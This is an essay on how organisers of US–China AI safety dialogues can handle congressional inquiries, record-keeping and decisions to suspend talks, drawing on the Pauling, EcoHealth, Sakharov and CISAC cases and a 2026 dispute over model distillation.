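If a committee called the Americans to a hearing about their hospital test, its staff would probably start by asking for names, payments and notes. Scientists who face such demands may or may not have what investigators want. In 1960 the chemist Linus Pauling had the names a Senate subcommittee wanted and refused to hand them over. Sixty years later EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied diseases in wild animals, was required to produce laboratory records from Wuhan that it had never held.

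### The names behind Pauling's petition

In January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations a petition for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. Eventually 11,021 scientists from 49 countries signed it. On 21 June 1960 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, with Senator Dodd presiding, ordered him to name the scientists who had helped circulate it.

According to *The Case of Dr. Pauling*, a defence of the subcommittee, the senators wanted to know whether communists had helped organise the petition and whether Soviet propagandists had used it. They asked for the original signatures and the letters that had come with them. Asking for the signatures was fair, since Pauling had filed typewritten lists and nobody can verify a typed name. But the letters would have shown who had collected signatures for him, and collecting them was legal.

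According to the Federation of American Scientists newsletter *Arms Control Debate Highlights UN General Assembly* (1960), Pauling was willing to name the Americans he had asked to circulate the petition but not those who had done so, because he was convinced that the names "would be used for reprisals". Time noted that he relied on "conscience, morality and justice" rather than a constitutional privilege, which left him legally exposed. The Fifth Amendment protects witnesses from incriminating themselves but does not let them shield other people. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had upheld the conviction of Lloyd Barenblatt, a former psychology teacher who had refused on free-speech grounds to tell a House committee about his political associations.

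Pauling asked a federal court to block the order, but the judge held that courts could not review it, and an appeals court also turned him down. On 11 October he testified for four hours and still refused to comply. The senators released him from the subpoena without deciding whether to seek a contempt citation, and they never sought one. Pauling had a Nobel Prize, and jailing him for protecting younger colleagues would have looked terrible. A less famous scientist could not count on the same restraint.

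He never gave the subcommittee his helpers' names, and it retaliated in print. *Pro-Soviet Bias* (The Press, 1961) reported that in March 1961 the subcommittee accused him of "consistent pro-Soviet bias". The Academy of Achievement, which publishes biographies of prominent people, says that because of his campaigning he lost friends, research money and the post he had held for 33 years at the California Institute of Technology. His refusal was one episode in a long campaign, so it cannot explain all of these losses.

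### Pauling's libel suits

Pauling also complained that the *New York Times* had made him look like a communist sympathiser, and he called Dodd a "militarist". Time's *He Believes* gives Dodd's answer: "He believes he is working for peace. I know I am working for peace." The insult let Dodd talk about his own motives instead of defending the demand for names.

In September 1961 Pauling sued the publisher of the *St. Louis Globe-Democrat*, which had wrongly reported that he had been cited for contempt. The jury found for the newspaper. On appeal, Judge Harry Blackmun wrote that nobody questioned Pauling's standing as a scholar and scientist, but his prominence had become a legal disadvantage. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court had made it much harder for public officials to win libel suits. *The Enduring Significance of New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (Barbas, 2024)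 explains that, under that ruling and later ones, public officials and public figures have to show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

Pauling held no office, but in June 1966 the appeals court applied the *Sullivan* rule to him. Rogers, Larkin and colleagues, who were defending the Associated Press in another libel case, promptly drew the Supreme Court's attention to the decision, which they described as covering prominent people who voluntarily enter a public controversy. Pauling had settled an earlier suit against a newspaper in Bellingham, Washington. After *Sullivan*, a judge threw out his suit against the magazine *National Review*.

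Scientists who sign declarations about China and give interviews may well count as public figures too, so a quieter scientist has a better chance of winning a libel suit. In 1979 the Supreme Court let Ronald Hutchinson, who studied aggression in monkeys, sue Senator William Proxmire for mocking his research in a press release and newsletters. The Court held that Hutchinson was not a public figure, and that a senator's immunity for speeches in Congress did not cover such publicity. Proxmire settled. Still, suing would be a poor choice for most dialogues, because the defendant's lawyers could demand the organiser's emails and question the participants under oath.

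### EcoHealth Alliance and the Wuhan laboratory

In 2014 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, gave EcoHealth a grant to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would infect people. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. From 2016 a safety condition in the grant required EcoHealth to tell NIH immediately if an engineered virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent strain.

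HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), from the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, records most of what followed.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 April 2020 | NIH tells EcoHealth to stop paying the Wuhan institute while it reviews allegations that the institute released the COVID-19 virus |
| 24 April 2020 | NIH terminates the grant |
| 8 July 2020 | NIH reinstates the grant after an appeal and immediately suspends it |
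| 3 August 2021 | EcoHealth submits a progress report due in September 2019 |
| November 2021 and January 2022 | NIH asks for the Wuhan laboratory's notebooks |
| August 2022 | NIH ends the Wuhan part of the project |
| September 2023 | HHS bars the Wuhan institute from federal funds for ten years |
| May 2024 | EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, testifies to a House subcommittee, and HHS suspends EcoHealth's federal funding |
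| January 2025 | HHS bars EcoHealth for five years, counted from the suspension |

NIH let a revised project resume in 2023 without the Wuhan institute.

EcoHealth had a legitimate grievance at the start. NIH terminated its grant "for convenience", and the HHS Office of Inspector General (2023) found in *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* that this was not a valid reason. The termination letter also failed to explain EcoHealth's right to appeal. When NIH reinstated the grant, it told EcoHealth to arrange for outside inspectors to examine the Wuhan laboratory and find out whether staff had the virus before December 2019. EcoHealth, an American non-profit, had no power to make a Chinese state laboratory agree to that.

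The auditors faulted both NIH and EcoHealth. NIH should have asked about the missing progress report within 30 days but took almost two years. It had also never explained how EcoHealth was supposed to give "immediate" notice of unexpected virus growth. EcoHealth had failed to report its payments to other institutions for years and had charged NIH $89,171 in costs that the rules did not allow.

The missing notebooks did EcoHealth more damage than the money. When the late report arrived, NIH concluded that one experiment had probably exceeded the growth limit. Daszak replied that EcoHealth had already reported the same experiment in April 2018 and that it was "very important that these facts be acknowledged". NIH asked for the original notebooks to check. EcoHealth had no copies. It forwarded NIH's requests to Wuhan and received nothing.

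Officials disagreed about whether EcoHealth's contract gave it a right to the notebooks. The HHS Office of Inspector General said the agreements allowed EcoHealth to examine its partners' records, while NIH said the Wuhan agreement lacked the required clause. The disagreement hardly mattered by then, because nobody could have enforced such a clause in Wuhan. EcoHealth's staff could have asked for copies at any of the at least 20 in-person meetings they had with their Wuhan colleagues between 2014 and 2019, when the institute was still cooperating.

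EcoHealth also said that a fault had locked it out of NIH's reporting system, but it could not support this explanation. NIH's logs showed no lockout and recorded visits on 72 days during the delay. Daszak had given a simpler reason in an October 2021 email, writing that once NIH renewed the grant, "we assumed we didn't need to" file. HHS might have forgiven that mistake, but it treated the lockout story as a failure to cooperate.

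### What the debarment did not settle

The House subcommittee's Republicans and Democrats disagreed about much of the pandemic, but both parties' staff criticised EcoHealth. The Democrats wrote in the title of their May 2024 report that EcoHealth had not caused the pandemic but had engaged in "questionable professional conduct". EcoHealth had therefore lost the people most likely to defend it against a partisan attack. The House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025) attributed the debarment to evidence from the subcommittee's investigation.

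HHS debarred EcoHealth because of the late report, unsupported claims, missing records and poor internal controls. It did not find that EcoHealth's research had started the pandemic. NIH had told the auditors that it did not believe either of the disputed experiments was associated with the virus that causes COVID-19.

The origin of the pandemic is still unresolved. The Bureau's *Former Senior Adviser in Fauci's Institute Admits COVID-Records Conspiracy* reports that the FBI favours a laboratory accident with moderate confidence and that the CIA considers a research-related origin more likely than a natural one. In 2023, the National Intelligence Council and four other American intelligence bodies leaned towards natural exposure, with low confidence. The missing notebooks do not settle the question, but without them EcoHealth cannot prove its innocent account of the experiments, even if that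 account is true.

EcoHealth dismissed Daszak on 6 January 2025 and offered to accept an independent monitor and stop funding work on engineered viruses. The HHS official in charge wrote that the changes "came too late". The official set the debarment at five years, although debarments normally last no more than three. The same offer might have been more persuasive in 2021, before NIH had asked twice for notebooks.

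David Morens, a friend of Daszak's and a senior adviser at NIH's infectious disease institute, made matters worse when he tried to help Daszak's group recover the grant. The Justice Department's *Former Senior NIAID Official Indicted for Concealing Federal Records During COVID-19 Pandemic* alleges that he and others agreed in writing to use his private email account so that the public could not obtain their messages. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy in August 2026, and the judge set sentencing for 12 November (Associated Press, *Ex-Fauci adviser pleads guilty to plotting to conceal COVID-19 research records*, 2026). Congressional records identified Daszak as one of the others, but prosecutors had not charged him by 20 August, according to *Former Top Fauci Adviser Pleads Guilty to Charges* (2026). Trying to restore a wrongly terminated grant was a respectable aim, and Morens could have argued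 for it openly from his official account. Officials who brief an AI channel should also use their official email.

Pauling could refuse because he had taken no federal money for the petition and his only obligation to the senators was to obey a subpoena. EcoHealth had agreed to give NIH access to its records when it accepted the grant. A privately funded AI dialogue is closer to Pauling's situation, but any participant who uses a federal grant for the joint work may be in the same position as EcoHealth.

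### The China Initiative

Scientists of Chinese descent have more to fear from an inquiry than their colleagues. In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to prosecute economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors also used it against academics who had allegedly hidden Chinese jobs or income from American funders. A 2021 investigation by *MIT Technology Review* found that, of about 150 defendants, nearly nine in ten were of Chinese descent and only about a quarter had been convicted. Some cases were still open and some defendants were out of reach in China, so the conviction figure makes the programme look a little weaker than it was.

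Two universities gave very different support to professors facing charges. Prosecutors accused Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee of hiding a post at a Chinese university while he worked on NASA grants. The Wolf Amendment made such ties sensitive. The university dismissed him. A jury could not agree on a verdict, a judge acquitted him in September 2021, and the university later took him back. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), over Chinese ties he had not listed in a grant application to the Energy Department. MIT paid for his defence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 2022 after the department told them that its form had not required him to list those ties.

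Some cases collapsed, but in December 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent, of lying to investigators about his paid work for a university in Wuhan. The Justice Department ended the China Initiative two months later. Matthew Olsen, who made the decision, said he had found no prejudice in the prosecutions but that the Initiative had created a harmful perception of bias. The House voted in 2024 to revive it under another name, but the bill did not become law.

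The fear spread far beyond the defendants. In 2023, Yu Xie, a sociologist at Princeton, and four colleagues published a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Of the respondents, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers and 65% said they worried about collaborating with China. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. A group that had campaigned against the Initiative ran the survey, and frightened people may have been more likely to respond. Even if the true figures are much lower, many of the Americans who best understand Chinese AI research will hesitate to accept an invitation to a dialogue.

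An organiser should lower the risk of attending for Chinese American scientists rather than stop inviting them, which would be discriminatory and lose their expertise. Every American participant should tell their employer about the trip in writing, along with any Chinese title or payment, and check what their funders require. Chen's case shows the value of keeping a copy of each form and its instructions, because the rules may have changed by the time somebody asks. The organiser should hire interpreters and not ask a Chinese American scientist to translate or carry private messages, since an investigator may later mistake such favours for something worse.

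### What to record

NIH's requests to EcoHealth are a useful guide to what investigators want. The NIH official who wrote to EcoHealth about the late report asked for agreements with partners and audit reports, among other things (Lauer 2021). An AI channel needs fewer records, but they should let an outsider reconstruct what happened.

| When | What to keep | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Reasons for each invitation, participants' official posts, funding, and letters to the government | Who chose these people, and who knew? |
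| During | Attendance, and a copy of every file, slide and paper that either side gave the other | What did China get? |
| During joint tests | Both sides' raw results, logs and software versions | Did the experiment happen as described? |
| After | Accounts, drafts of any statement, and a dated note of problems | Who changed the text, and what went wrong? |

The two sides should exchange raw results before anyone drafts the paper, because by the time an inquiry begins, the Chinese scientists may need permission to answer an email. If the Chinese laboratory cannot release its logs, the Americans should not vouch for its data, however much they trust their colleagues. They can describe the scores as self-reported or leave them out.

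Discussion notes need more restraint, because a subpoena can reach whatever the organiser has kept. Like a debriefing for officials, they can cover the arguments without naming who made them. The organiser can also set a date for destroying rough notes, as long as the rule is in place before any trouble starts. Once an inquiry seems likely, the organiser has to stop all deletion, because destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a serious crime.

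### Who answers and when to call a lawyer

One person should answer factual questions and keep a list of the answers they give. That person need not be the public spokesperson, who may know little about the accounts. Colleagues who explain a problem from memory will contradict one another, and EcoHealth contradicted itself even though the same man gave the explanations. If nobody knows the answer yet, the person replying should say so and give a date for a fuller reply.

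How much the organiser must provide depends on who is asking.

| Request | Duty to comply | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from a member of Congress | Usually none | Send public records and correct any errors |
| Committee subpoena | Yes, unless a valid legal objection applies | Have a lawyer negotiate what it covers |
| Records request from a federal funder | Yes, if the grant terms cover the records | Supply them, or explain any gap at once |
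| Visit from FBI agents | No duty to give an interview | Take their names and call a lawyer |

A subpoena, a visit from investigators or any suggestion that someone broke the law requires a lawyer. Lying to federal agents is a crime, even in an informal conversation. The organisation's lawyer represents the organisation, whose interests may differ from a participant's, so the budget should cover separate legal advice for participants. Chinese American scientists are likely to need this advice first, and they should know it is available before they travel.

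Courts are still reluctant to stop a congressional subpoena in advance. In the 1970s the same Senate subcommittee that had questioned Pauling subpoenaed an anti-war group's bank records. The group sued to protect its donors, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that judges could not intervene. An organiser who withholds names, as Pauling did, may therefore protect people less than he did, because a bank, hotel or email company might hold the same names and could be subpoenaed for them. Organisers should explain this to Chinese participants before they accept an invitation. Organisers cannot promise secrecy, but they can promise to resist a demand for private names and to warn people if they fail.

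The organiser can prevent some inquiries by publishing the funders, the official posts of everyone who has agreed to be named, and a list of the materials exchanged. It should also report its own mistakes promptly, because a funder who hears from the organiser in the first week that some logs are missing will probably ask for a plan to recover them, while one who finds out two years later will ask what else is missing.

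A correction works best when it addresses a specific false statement and admits whatever is true in the accusation, as the American Pugwash scientists did in their public letter about Eaton. Sanders's reply about Trump and Xi was a good line but gave no facts about his guests. The organiser should send the correction to the reporter or committee with a document attached, and publish it on the channel's website. The correction should leave out the critic's motives and anything the organiser cannot yet prove.

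### Replying to a committee's letter

Suppose the chair of a House committee sends a letter, not a subpoena, to the American organiser of the hospital test. The chair claims that the project "gave Chinese hackers a weapon" and that one participant's university does military research, and asks for the software, all notes, details of the project's funding and the names of everyone who attended, all within two weeks.

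The organiser stops all deletion that day, calls a lawyer and warns the participants. The funding list and the published part of the software are already online, so the reply can include them immediately. It also includes the reviewers' dated decision to withhold most of the practice tasks, which is better evidence against the claim about a weapon than a statement of good intentions.

The chair is right that the university has a defence laboratory. The organiser missed it because the participant works in a different department. The reply admits this, gives the participant's actual post and lists the three files the participant received, all public.

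Two of the Chinese scientists had asked the organiser not to publish their names. In the reply, the organiser gives the number of attendees and the names of those who agreed to be named, and offers to discuss the rest. The organiser does not offer the two names in confidence, because committee staff cannot guarantee that members will keep them secret. If a subpoena follows, the lawyer can ask the committee to accept the two scientists' institutions and fields instead. If the committee refuses, the organiser would have to choose between naming them and risking contempt.

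## Deciding whether to suspend talks when the rival gives offence

Sometimes the scientists themselves demand that talks stop. When a rival government invades a neighbour or locks up a colleague, people who have defended a channel for years may no longer want to meet its representatives. The US National Academy of Sciences faced this problem in 1980. It stopped joint seminars with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and three months later set up a committee to discuss nuclear weapons with Soviet scientists.

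### What the Academy suspended

Andrei Sakharov helped to build the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later won the Nobel Peace Prize for defending human rights. After he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan, the Soviet authorities arrested him on 22 January 1980 and sent him to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners. Six days later the presidium of the Soviet Academy censured him, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Adopts Sakharov* (1980), but did not expel him.

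Philip Handler, the American academy's president, had warned by telegram in 1973, during an earlier campaign against Sakharov, that harassing or detaining him would have "severe effects" on relations between the two countries' scientists. Some people credited the telegram with saving Sakharov's membership. If Handler had done nothing in 1980, the Soviet Academy would have had little reason to heed another warning.

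The American academy's council voted by 10 to 3 to suspend joint symposia, seminars, workshops and new projects for six months. Nature's *Hamburg forum a success* (1980) reported that some of the three dissenters were thought to want a tougher measure, such as a year-long suspension. The first meeting to be dropped was a conference on lasers in Arizona, to which the organisers had invited 20 Americans and 15 Soviets.

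The council let individual scientists decide according to their own consciences whether to make visits, and such visits continued. That December, two Soviet scientists from a Moscow chemical physics institute met Harvard and MIT faculty during a month-long exchange visit (The Harvard Crimson, 1980). The council also exempted talks on arms control, according to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004).

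| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 January 1980 | Soviet authorities exile Sakharov |
| 25 February 1980 | The American academy's council meets and suspends joint seminars for six months, later extending the suspension |
| May 1980 | The academy founds its arms control committee, and an international boycott by scientists begins |
| 16 December 1980 | Soviet party secretaries approve preliminary arms control talks |
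| June 1981 | The two academies' specialists hold an exploratory meeting |
| January 1982 | Regular arms control meetings begin |
| 1985 | The council restores broad cooperation while Sakharov is still in exile |
| December 1986 | Mikhail Gorbachev allows Sakharov to return to Moscow |

The suspension carried little political risk at home. After the invasion of Afghanistan, the State Department had already deferred high-level exchanges and allowed lower-level ones only selectively. Handler told Congress that the academy agreed with this policy. Representative George Brown, a California Democrat, had introduced a bill to halt official exchanges for a year, so doing nothing would have been harder to defend. But Handler wanted individual Americans to tell Soviet officials that they would not come, rather than have the government order scientists to stay at home.

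### The boycott and the case for it

Many individuals went further than the academy. Andrew Sessler, a physicist at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, had helped found a group to defend the physicist Yuri Orlov and the computer specialist Anatoly Shcharansky, whom the Soviet authorities had imprisoned. More than 2,400 American scientists signed its first pledge. Most promised to withhold all personal cooperation, while others would keep to existing exchanges but skip conferences in the Soviet Union, according to JTA's *2400 U.S. Scientists Warn USSR*.

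After Sakharov's exile, the group added his name to its own and took the campaign abroad. Signers promised not to visit the Soviet Union or welcome Soviet scientists to their laboratories from 12 May 1980 until the end of a human rights conference due to open in Madrid that November. Sessler (1995), in *Physicists and the Eternal Struggle for Human Rights*, counted 7,900 participating scientists in 44 countries.

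The Federation of American Scientists proposed its own pledge, to last until Sakharov was free, and polled 1,280 members of the academy about it. In about eight days 260 replied, and 75% of them chose the pledge. Those roughly 195 people were 15% of those polled, so it is unclear what most members thought. Half of those who replied would also have cut off all federally funded exchange.

The campaigners argued on practical grounds that the Soviet Union needed foreign science and would make some concessions to keep it. Valentin Turchin, a physicist who had run the Moscow section of Amnesty International before emigrating, also argued that Western goodwill strengthened Soviet hawks. In his view, Soviet doves advised caution because they believed the West would hit back, and friendly gestures proved them wrong. Turchin proposed suspending all contacts for a fixed term, perhaps a year, and then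 deciding what to do next based on Soviet behaviour.

The moral argument for a boycott does not depend on whether it works. The Soviet Academy had publicly condemned Sakharov, and Americans who held a seminar with it would have helped it look respectable. A scientist can refuse to do that without expecting to free anybody. The dissidents had also asked for this kind of support. Within weeks of the first pledge, Sessler's group received a smuggled letter of praise from Sakharov and another dissident, Naum Meiman. Outsiders who say that a boycott hurts the people it is meant to help should find out what those people want.

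### The case for going

Physics Today's *Sakharov exile triggers reaction in US physics community* set out the arguments for keeping some contact. A broken exchange would be hard to restart, and most Soviet scientists had played no part in Sakharov's exile. Americans in Moscow could visit dissidents and find out what Soviet laboratories were doing. Kip Thorne, a Caltech physicist, kept researching gravitational waves with a colleague in Moscow because he thought contact between individual scientists was the "strongest and least noisy" channel between the two countries.

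Handler himself led the American delegation to a scientific forum in Hamburg in February, despite calls for a boycott. He told Congress that staying away would only spare the Soviet Union an international examination of its conduct. The Soviet delegates agreed to a final statement that described respect for human rights as one of the foundations of scientific cooperation but did not mention Sakharov.

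The host can also limit protests made in person. In November 1983, Soviet authorities expelled Norman Zabusky, a visiting American physicist, apparently to stop him from lecturing to scientists whom they had refused permission to emigrate. Physics Today's *Soviets expel Zabusky before lecture to 'refusenik' scientists* noted that this had not happened before in 25 years of exchanges between the academies.

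### Whether the suspension helped Sakharov

Sakharov stayed in Gorky for almost seven years. Shcharansky left the Soviet Union in a prisoner exchange in early 1986, and Orlov left in another that autumn. Governments arranged both exchanges, and Gorbachev's reforms probably did most to free Sakharov. The boycott most plausibly helped by keeping the three men famous, because a government can get more in return for releasing a well-known prisoner.

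By the mid-1980s, the academy's council had concluded that it could no longer plead effectively for persecuted scientists because its contacts with the Soviet Academy had dwindled. It restored the seminars in 1985, after considerable argument, although its reason for suspending them still applied. Renewed contact did not help the persecuted scientists much at first, because the Soviet Academy would take up only the cases of its own former employees, who made up less than a tenth of the names on the American lists.

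The council erred in tying an open-ended suspension to one man's freedom. The Soviet government could wait, and after five years the academy had to choose between keeping a policy it thought useless and appearing to surrender. The boycotters' pledge was better because it ended on a known occasion, when they could stop without admitting defeat or renew it if they still had the will.

### How the arms control committee worked

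The Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) began with 16 members under Marvin Goldberger, the president of Caltech. Soviet party papers in the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016) show that the Americans proposed the talks in Moscow in June 1980 and again in the United States that August. According to the Soviet Academy's report, the American academy's foreign secretary hoped the talks would help restore the meetings that his own side had broken off. A boycotter could fairly have complained that the American academy was already looking for a way to resume the meetings.

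Five party secretaries approved the preliminary talks in December. They also required the Soviet Academy to submit the delegation's membership and instructions for approval, as the party had done with Pugwash.

*Controlled Exchanges* (Wang 2019) describes CISAC in 1988, when it still had 16 members. Its chair was Wolfgang Panofsky, a particle physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project. Other members included Lew Allen, a former chief of staff of the Air Force; Michael May, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory; and Richard Garwin, who had worked on the hydrogen bomb. It would have been hard to dismiss them as dupes, because the government had trusted them with its nuclear secrets.

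The meetings were private, with no communiqués, joint statements or public reports. The academy marked its summary of a 1986 session with the Soviets "privileged". Panofsky said that Pugwash and similar groups tried to influence the public, whereas CISAC "must not". CISAC did publish studies, but in its own name and without Soviet signatures. This spared its members the quarrels that Pugwash's statements had caused in Washington.

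CISAC told American officials what it planned and what happened at the meetings. Before a 1988 trip to Beijing, the delegation spent a day at the academy, where State Department staff briefed it on how China made decisions about arms control. When a Chinese scientist asked whether the committee influenced policy, Panofsky answered that "we can't be certain".

In the same year, Panofsky said that all the money came from private foundations and funds the academy had built up. CISAC now also has public sponsors, according to the National Academies' *Committee on International Security and Arms Control*.

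### Why it lasted

CISAC had unusual protection from the people most likely to attack it on moral grounds, because their pledges to refuse scientific exchange made exceptions for talks like its own. Sessler's pledge permitted personal communication in the interests of human rights and world peace. The Federation's pledge exempted contacts about war and peace, which the Federation thought could matter more as the Cold War got worse. Garwin and the physicist Charles Townes signed the Federation's pledge and later served on CISAC. This was consistent, since they had refused only ordinary scientific exchange and kept talking about how to avoid a nuclear war.

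Critics in the Pentagon wanted to isolate Soviet science for a different reason. In the early 1980s they argued that Moscow was using every available means to get military technology. A panel the academy had appointed under Dale Corson of Cornell University replied in 1982 that universities and open scientific communication accounted for very little of the technology lost. But it acknowledged that the Soviets had sometimes assigned visitors on the academies' exchange programme to gather information outside their agreed fields. The academy had suspended seminars but continued the individual visits, which were more exposed to the charge of leaking technology.

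Funding probably mattered as much as membership or secrecy. The China-U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue also brought experienced people together to discuss nuclear weapons, but a Pentagon agency paid for almost all of it, as Pacific Forum (2024) explains. It stalled after the Trump administration cut the funding in 2019, according to The Express Tribune. CISAC had a permanent home and several sources of income, so no single official could end it by cancelling a grant.

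The academy also ran the ordinary seminars, and those stopped, so an institution's backing alone is not enough to keep talks going. CISAC also needed both governments to tolerate it. In the early 1980s they had few other ways to discuss arms control informally, and each could learn from the scientists without committing itself.

### The Chinese talks and the Tiananmen killings

Panofsky took the idea to Beijing in May 1988. He was known in China as an adviser on its new particle collider, and about 30 people came to hear him, including designers of China's nuclear weapons. Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of the weapons programme, stayed away. The physicist T. D. Lee, a friend of both men, arranged a lunch at which Zhu promised to do his best to set up a Chinese group.

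Six Chinese specialists attended the first formal session that October. Zhu had obtained permission from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. He did not attend, but the Chinese participants reported to him every night and he suggested what they should ask and say the next day. At the closing banquet Panofsky gave him a brief report on the talks. Zhu did not seem interested in the details, presumably because he already knew them, but he said the discussions should continue.

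On 4 June 1989, Chinese troops killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more, while crushing the protests around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. The American academy halted its exchanges with China, and CISAC's planned meetings in the United States in 1989 and 1990 apparently did not take place. Wang thinks the halt was the most likely reason. The two sides did not meet again until October 1991, in Irvine, California, where Zhu led the Chinese delegation.

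In 1980 the academy had exempted arms control from its protest, but in 1989 the Chinese talks seem to have stopped along with everything else. There had been only one formal session and there was no regular Chinese committee, so the talks were easier to interrupt. There was a good case for stopping, because the killings were much worse than the exile of one man, and a photograph of American scientists welcoming Chinese weapons designers that summer would have been hard to defend. The pause did not end Chinese interest, since Zhu was recruiting more arms control specialists in 1990.

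President George H. W. Bush took a riskier approach in 1989, publicly suspending high-level contacts with Beijing in June and secretly sending his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, there in July. When the trip became public in December, critics accused Bush of deceiving the country. An organiser who suspends most contacts but keeps one open should announce the exception along with the suspension.

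Panofsky believed later talks helped persuade Beijing to stop insisting on a right to "peaceful" nuclear explosions for engineering, which removed an obstacle to arms control treaties. But He Zuoxiu, a Chinese physicist who had defended such explosions, said he changed his mind because of the pollution they would cause.

Critics could also point out that Zhu and his colleagues followed arms control closely enough to foresee a complete test ban, and persuaded their government to speed up its nuclear tests before the ban came. China finished its last series in July 1996. The talks helped them build the expertise to prepare for a ban, though they did not need CISAC to know that Washington wanted one.

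The Chinese talks continued after the exchange between weapons laboratories collapsed in 1999, and the two sides published a bilingual glossary of nuclear terms in 2008. The National Academies' *CISAC Security Dialogues* lists the talks as ongoing. They now have one strand on nuclear arms with China's weapons establishment and another on cyber security with Chinese military institutes. The cyber security strand is closer to AI and would be harder to defend before a hostile committee.

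### When the Americans gave offence

On 1 May 1960, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane deep inside its territory, and Khrushchev used the incident to break up the summit in Paris. This gave Soviet scientists a good excuse not to host that year's Pugwash conference in Moscow, but they held it anyway. Several Americans stayed away because they feared political attacks at home.

If the Soviet hosts had cancelled the talks, Jerome Wiesner would have lost one of his best chances to learn in person that Moscow was open to a test ban. The Soviet party had its own reasons for going ahead, including propaganda, but these selfish motives did not make the decision unwise.

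### The model-copying dispute of 2026

An accusation of theft put the official AI talks at risk in July 2026. On 22 July, American officials said the Chinese company Moonshot had built its Kimi K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a more advanced one, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of possible sanctions.

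The day before, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had reported that Bessent was expected to lead the American side in the new dialogue. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told Reuters that if Washington punished Chinese companies, Beijing's retaliation could "scuttle" both the dialogue and the summit planned for 24 September (*As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts*, 2026).

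The accusations became more formal on 8 September, when the FBI and two other agencies published an advisory that named Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, among others. The agencies said the copying was "likely with Chinese government awareness". *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reported that China's foreign ministry called the charges unfounded and, in the same reply, urged the two countries to cooperate more. The dialogue still opened later that month.

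Neither government has explained why the talks went ahead. The most likely reason is that Washington had accused Chinese companies but not yet punished them. China's commerce ministry defended distillation as a common and neutral technique and threatened countermeasures only if the United States acted against Chinese firms on that pretext (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Beijing could therefore reject the charge without cancelling anything. Both governments also had a summit to prepare, and Bessent, who had issued the US threat, could decide how hard to press it.

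American officials also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "Kimi Panic needs to stop" and accused leading American laboratories of wanting the government to remove their competitors. The president had good reasons to wait, since his advisers were divided and his guest was arriving in two weeks.

There is no sign that the dispute stopped any unofficial channel. Western and Chinese authors published a joint study of verification in November. This is weak evidence, because they had probably done much of the work before July, and a scientist who quietly turns down an invitation leaves no public record. Most of the Chinese participants are academics, and the charge was against companies. An organiser who had invited a Moonshot engineer would have faced more difficulty, since sanctions might have made it illegal to pay for the engineer's travel.

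### Comparing the policies

A channel can respond to an outrage in several ways, and some of them can be combined.

| Policy | What it offers participants at home | Main danger | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend everything | Nobody can say they ignored the offence | The safety work stops too | The academy and China after June 1989 |
| Suspend the ceremonial part | A visible protest, with the working talks intact | Critics call the exception hypocritical | The academy and the Soviet Union in 1980 |
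| Continue while protesting | A record of what they said to the other side's face | The host ignores or expels them | Handler in Hamburg |
| Agree conditions in advance | A decision that follows a rule older than the crisis | A threat they must carry out or abandon | Handler's telegram of 1973 |

The academy's seminars were serious science, but they also had a ceremonial role. They were highly visible and, according to the National Research Council's history, showed both countries' scientists that cooperation with a rival was acceptable. After Sakharov's exile, the academy no longer wanted to send that message. In AI safety talks, the equivalents are banquets, joint declarations and speeches at a government's showcase conference.

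The argument for talking most when relations are worst applies only to talks that might reduce the danger. Two governments that have stopped speaking are more likely to misread an accident, so there is a strong case for continuing a group that works on how to report AI incidents. That reasoning did not apply to a seminar on experimental psychology, one of those the academy cancelled. If organisers call every meeting too important to interrupt, people will stop believing them about the few that are.

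Exempting safety talks from suspension also has a drawback, as Turchin would have recognised, because a government that knows the talks will continue whatever it does has one less reason to behave well. The drawback is probably small, since few governments would free a dissident to save a workshop. It is much larger when the offence concerns the talks themselves. If Chinese police detained a scientist for something he had said at a meeting, continuing would put his colleagues in danger and might suggest that the Americans accepted his arrest. The organiser should then suspend the talks until the remaining Chinese scientists can say privately whether they want to go on.

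### Writing the rule before the crisis

Suppose the American organiser of the hospital test writes a page of rules before the next meeting and gives it to the sponsor and the Chinese laboratory. Under these rules, if either government does something that many participants find intolerable, the organiser will cancel the dinner and press event but hold the technical session. Anyone may withdraw without giving a reason. If either government detains a participant for taking part, all meetings will stop and the organiser will review the decision every three months. Whatever happens, each laboratory will keep a named contact for urgent warnings about a dangerous model.

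Eight months later, Chinese police detain a well-known computer scientist who has criticised censorship and has no connection with the test. Four of the twelve Americans withdraw. The other eight go to Singapore, where there is no dinner, and sign a letter about the case in their own names. They do not ask the Chinese participants to sign it or to comment.

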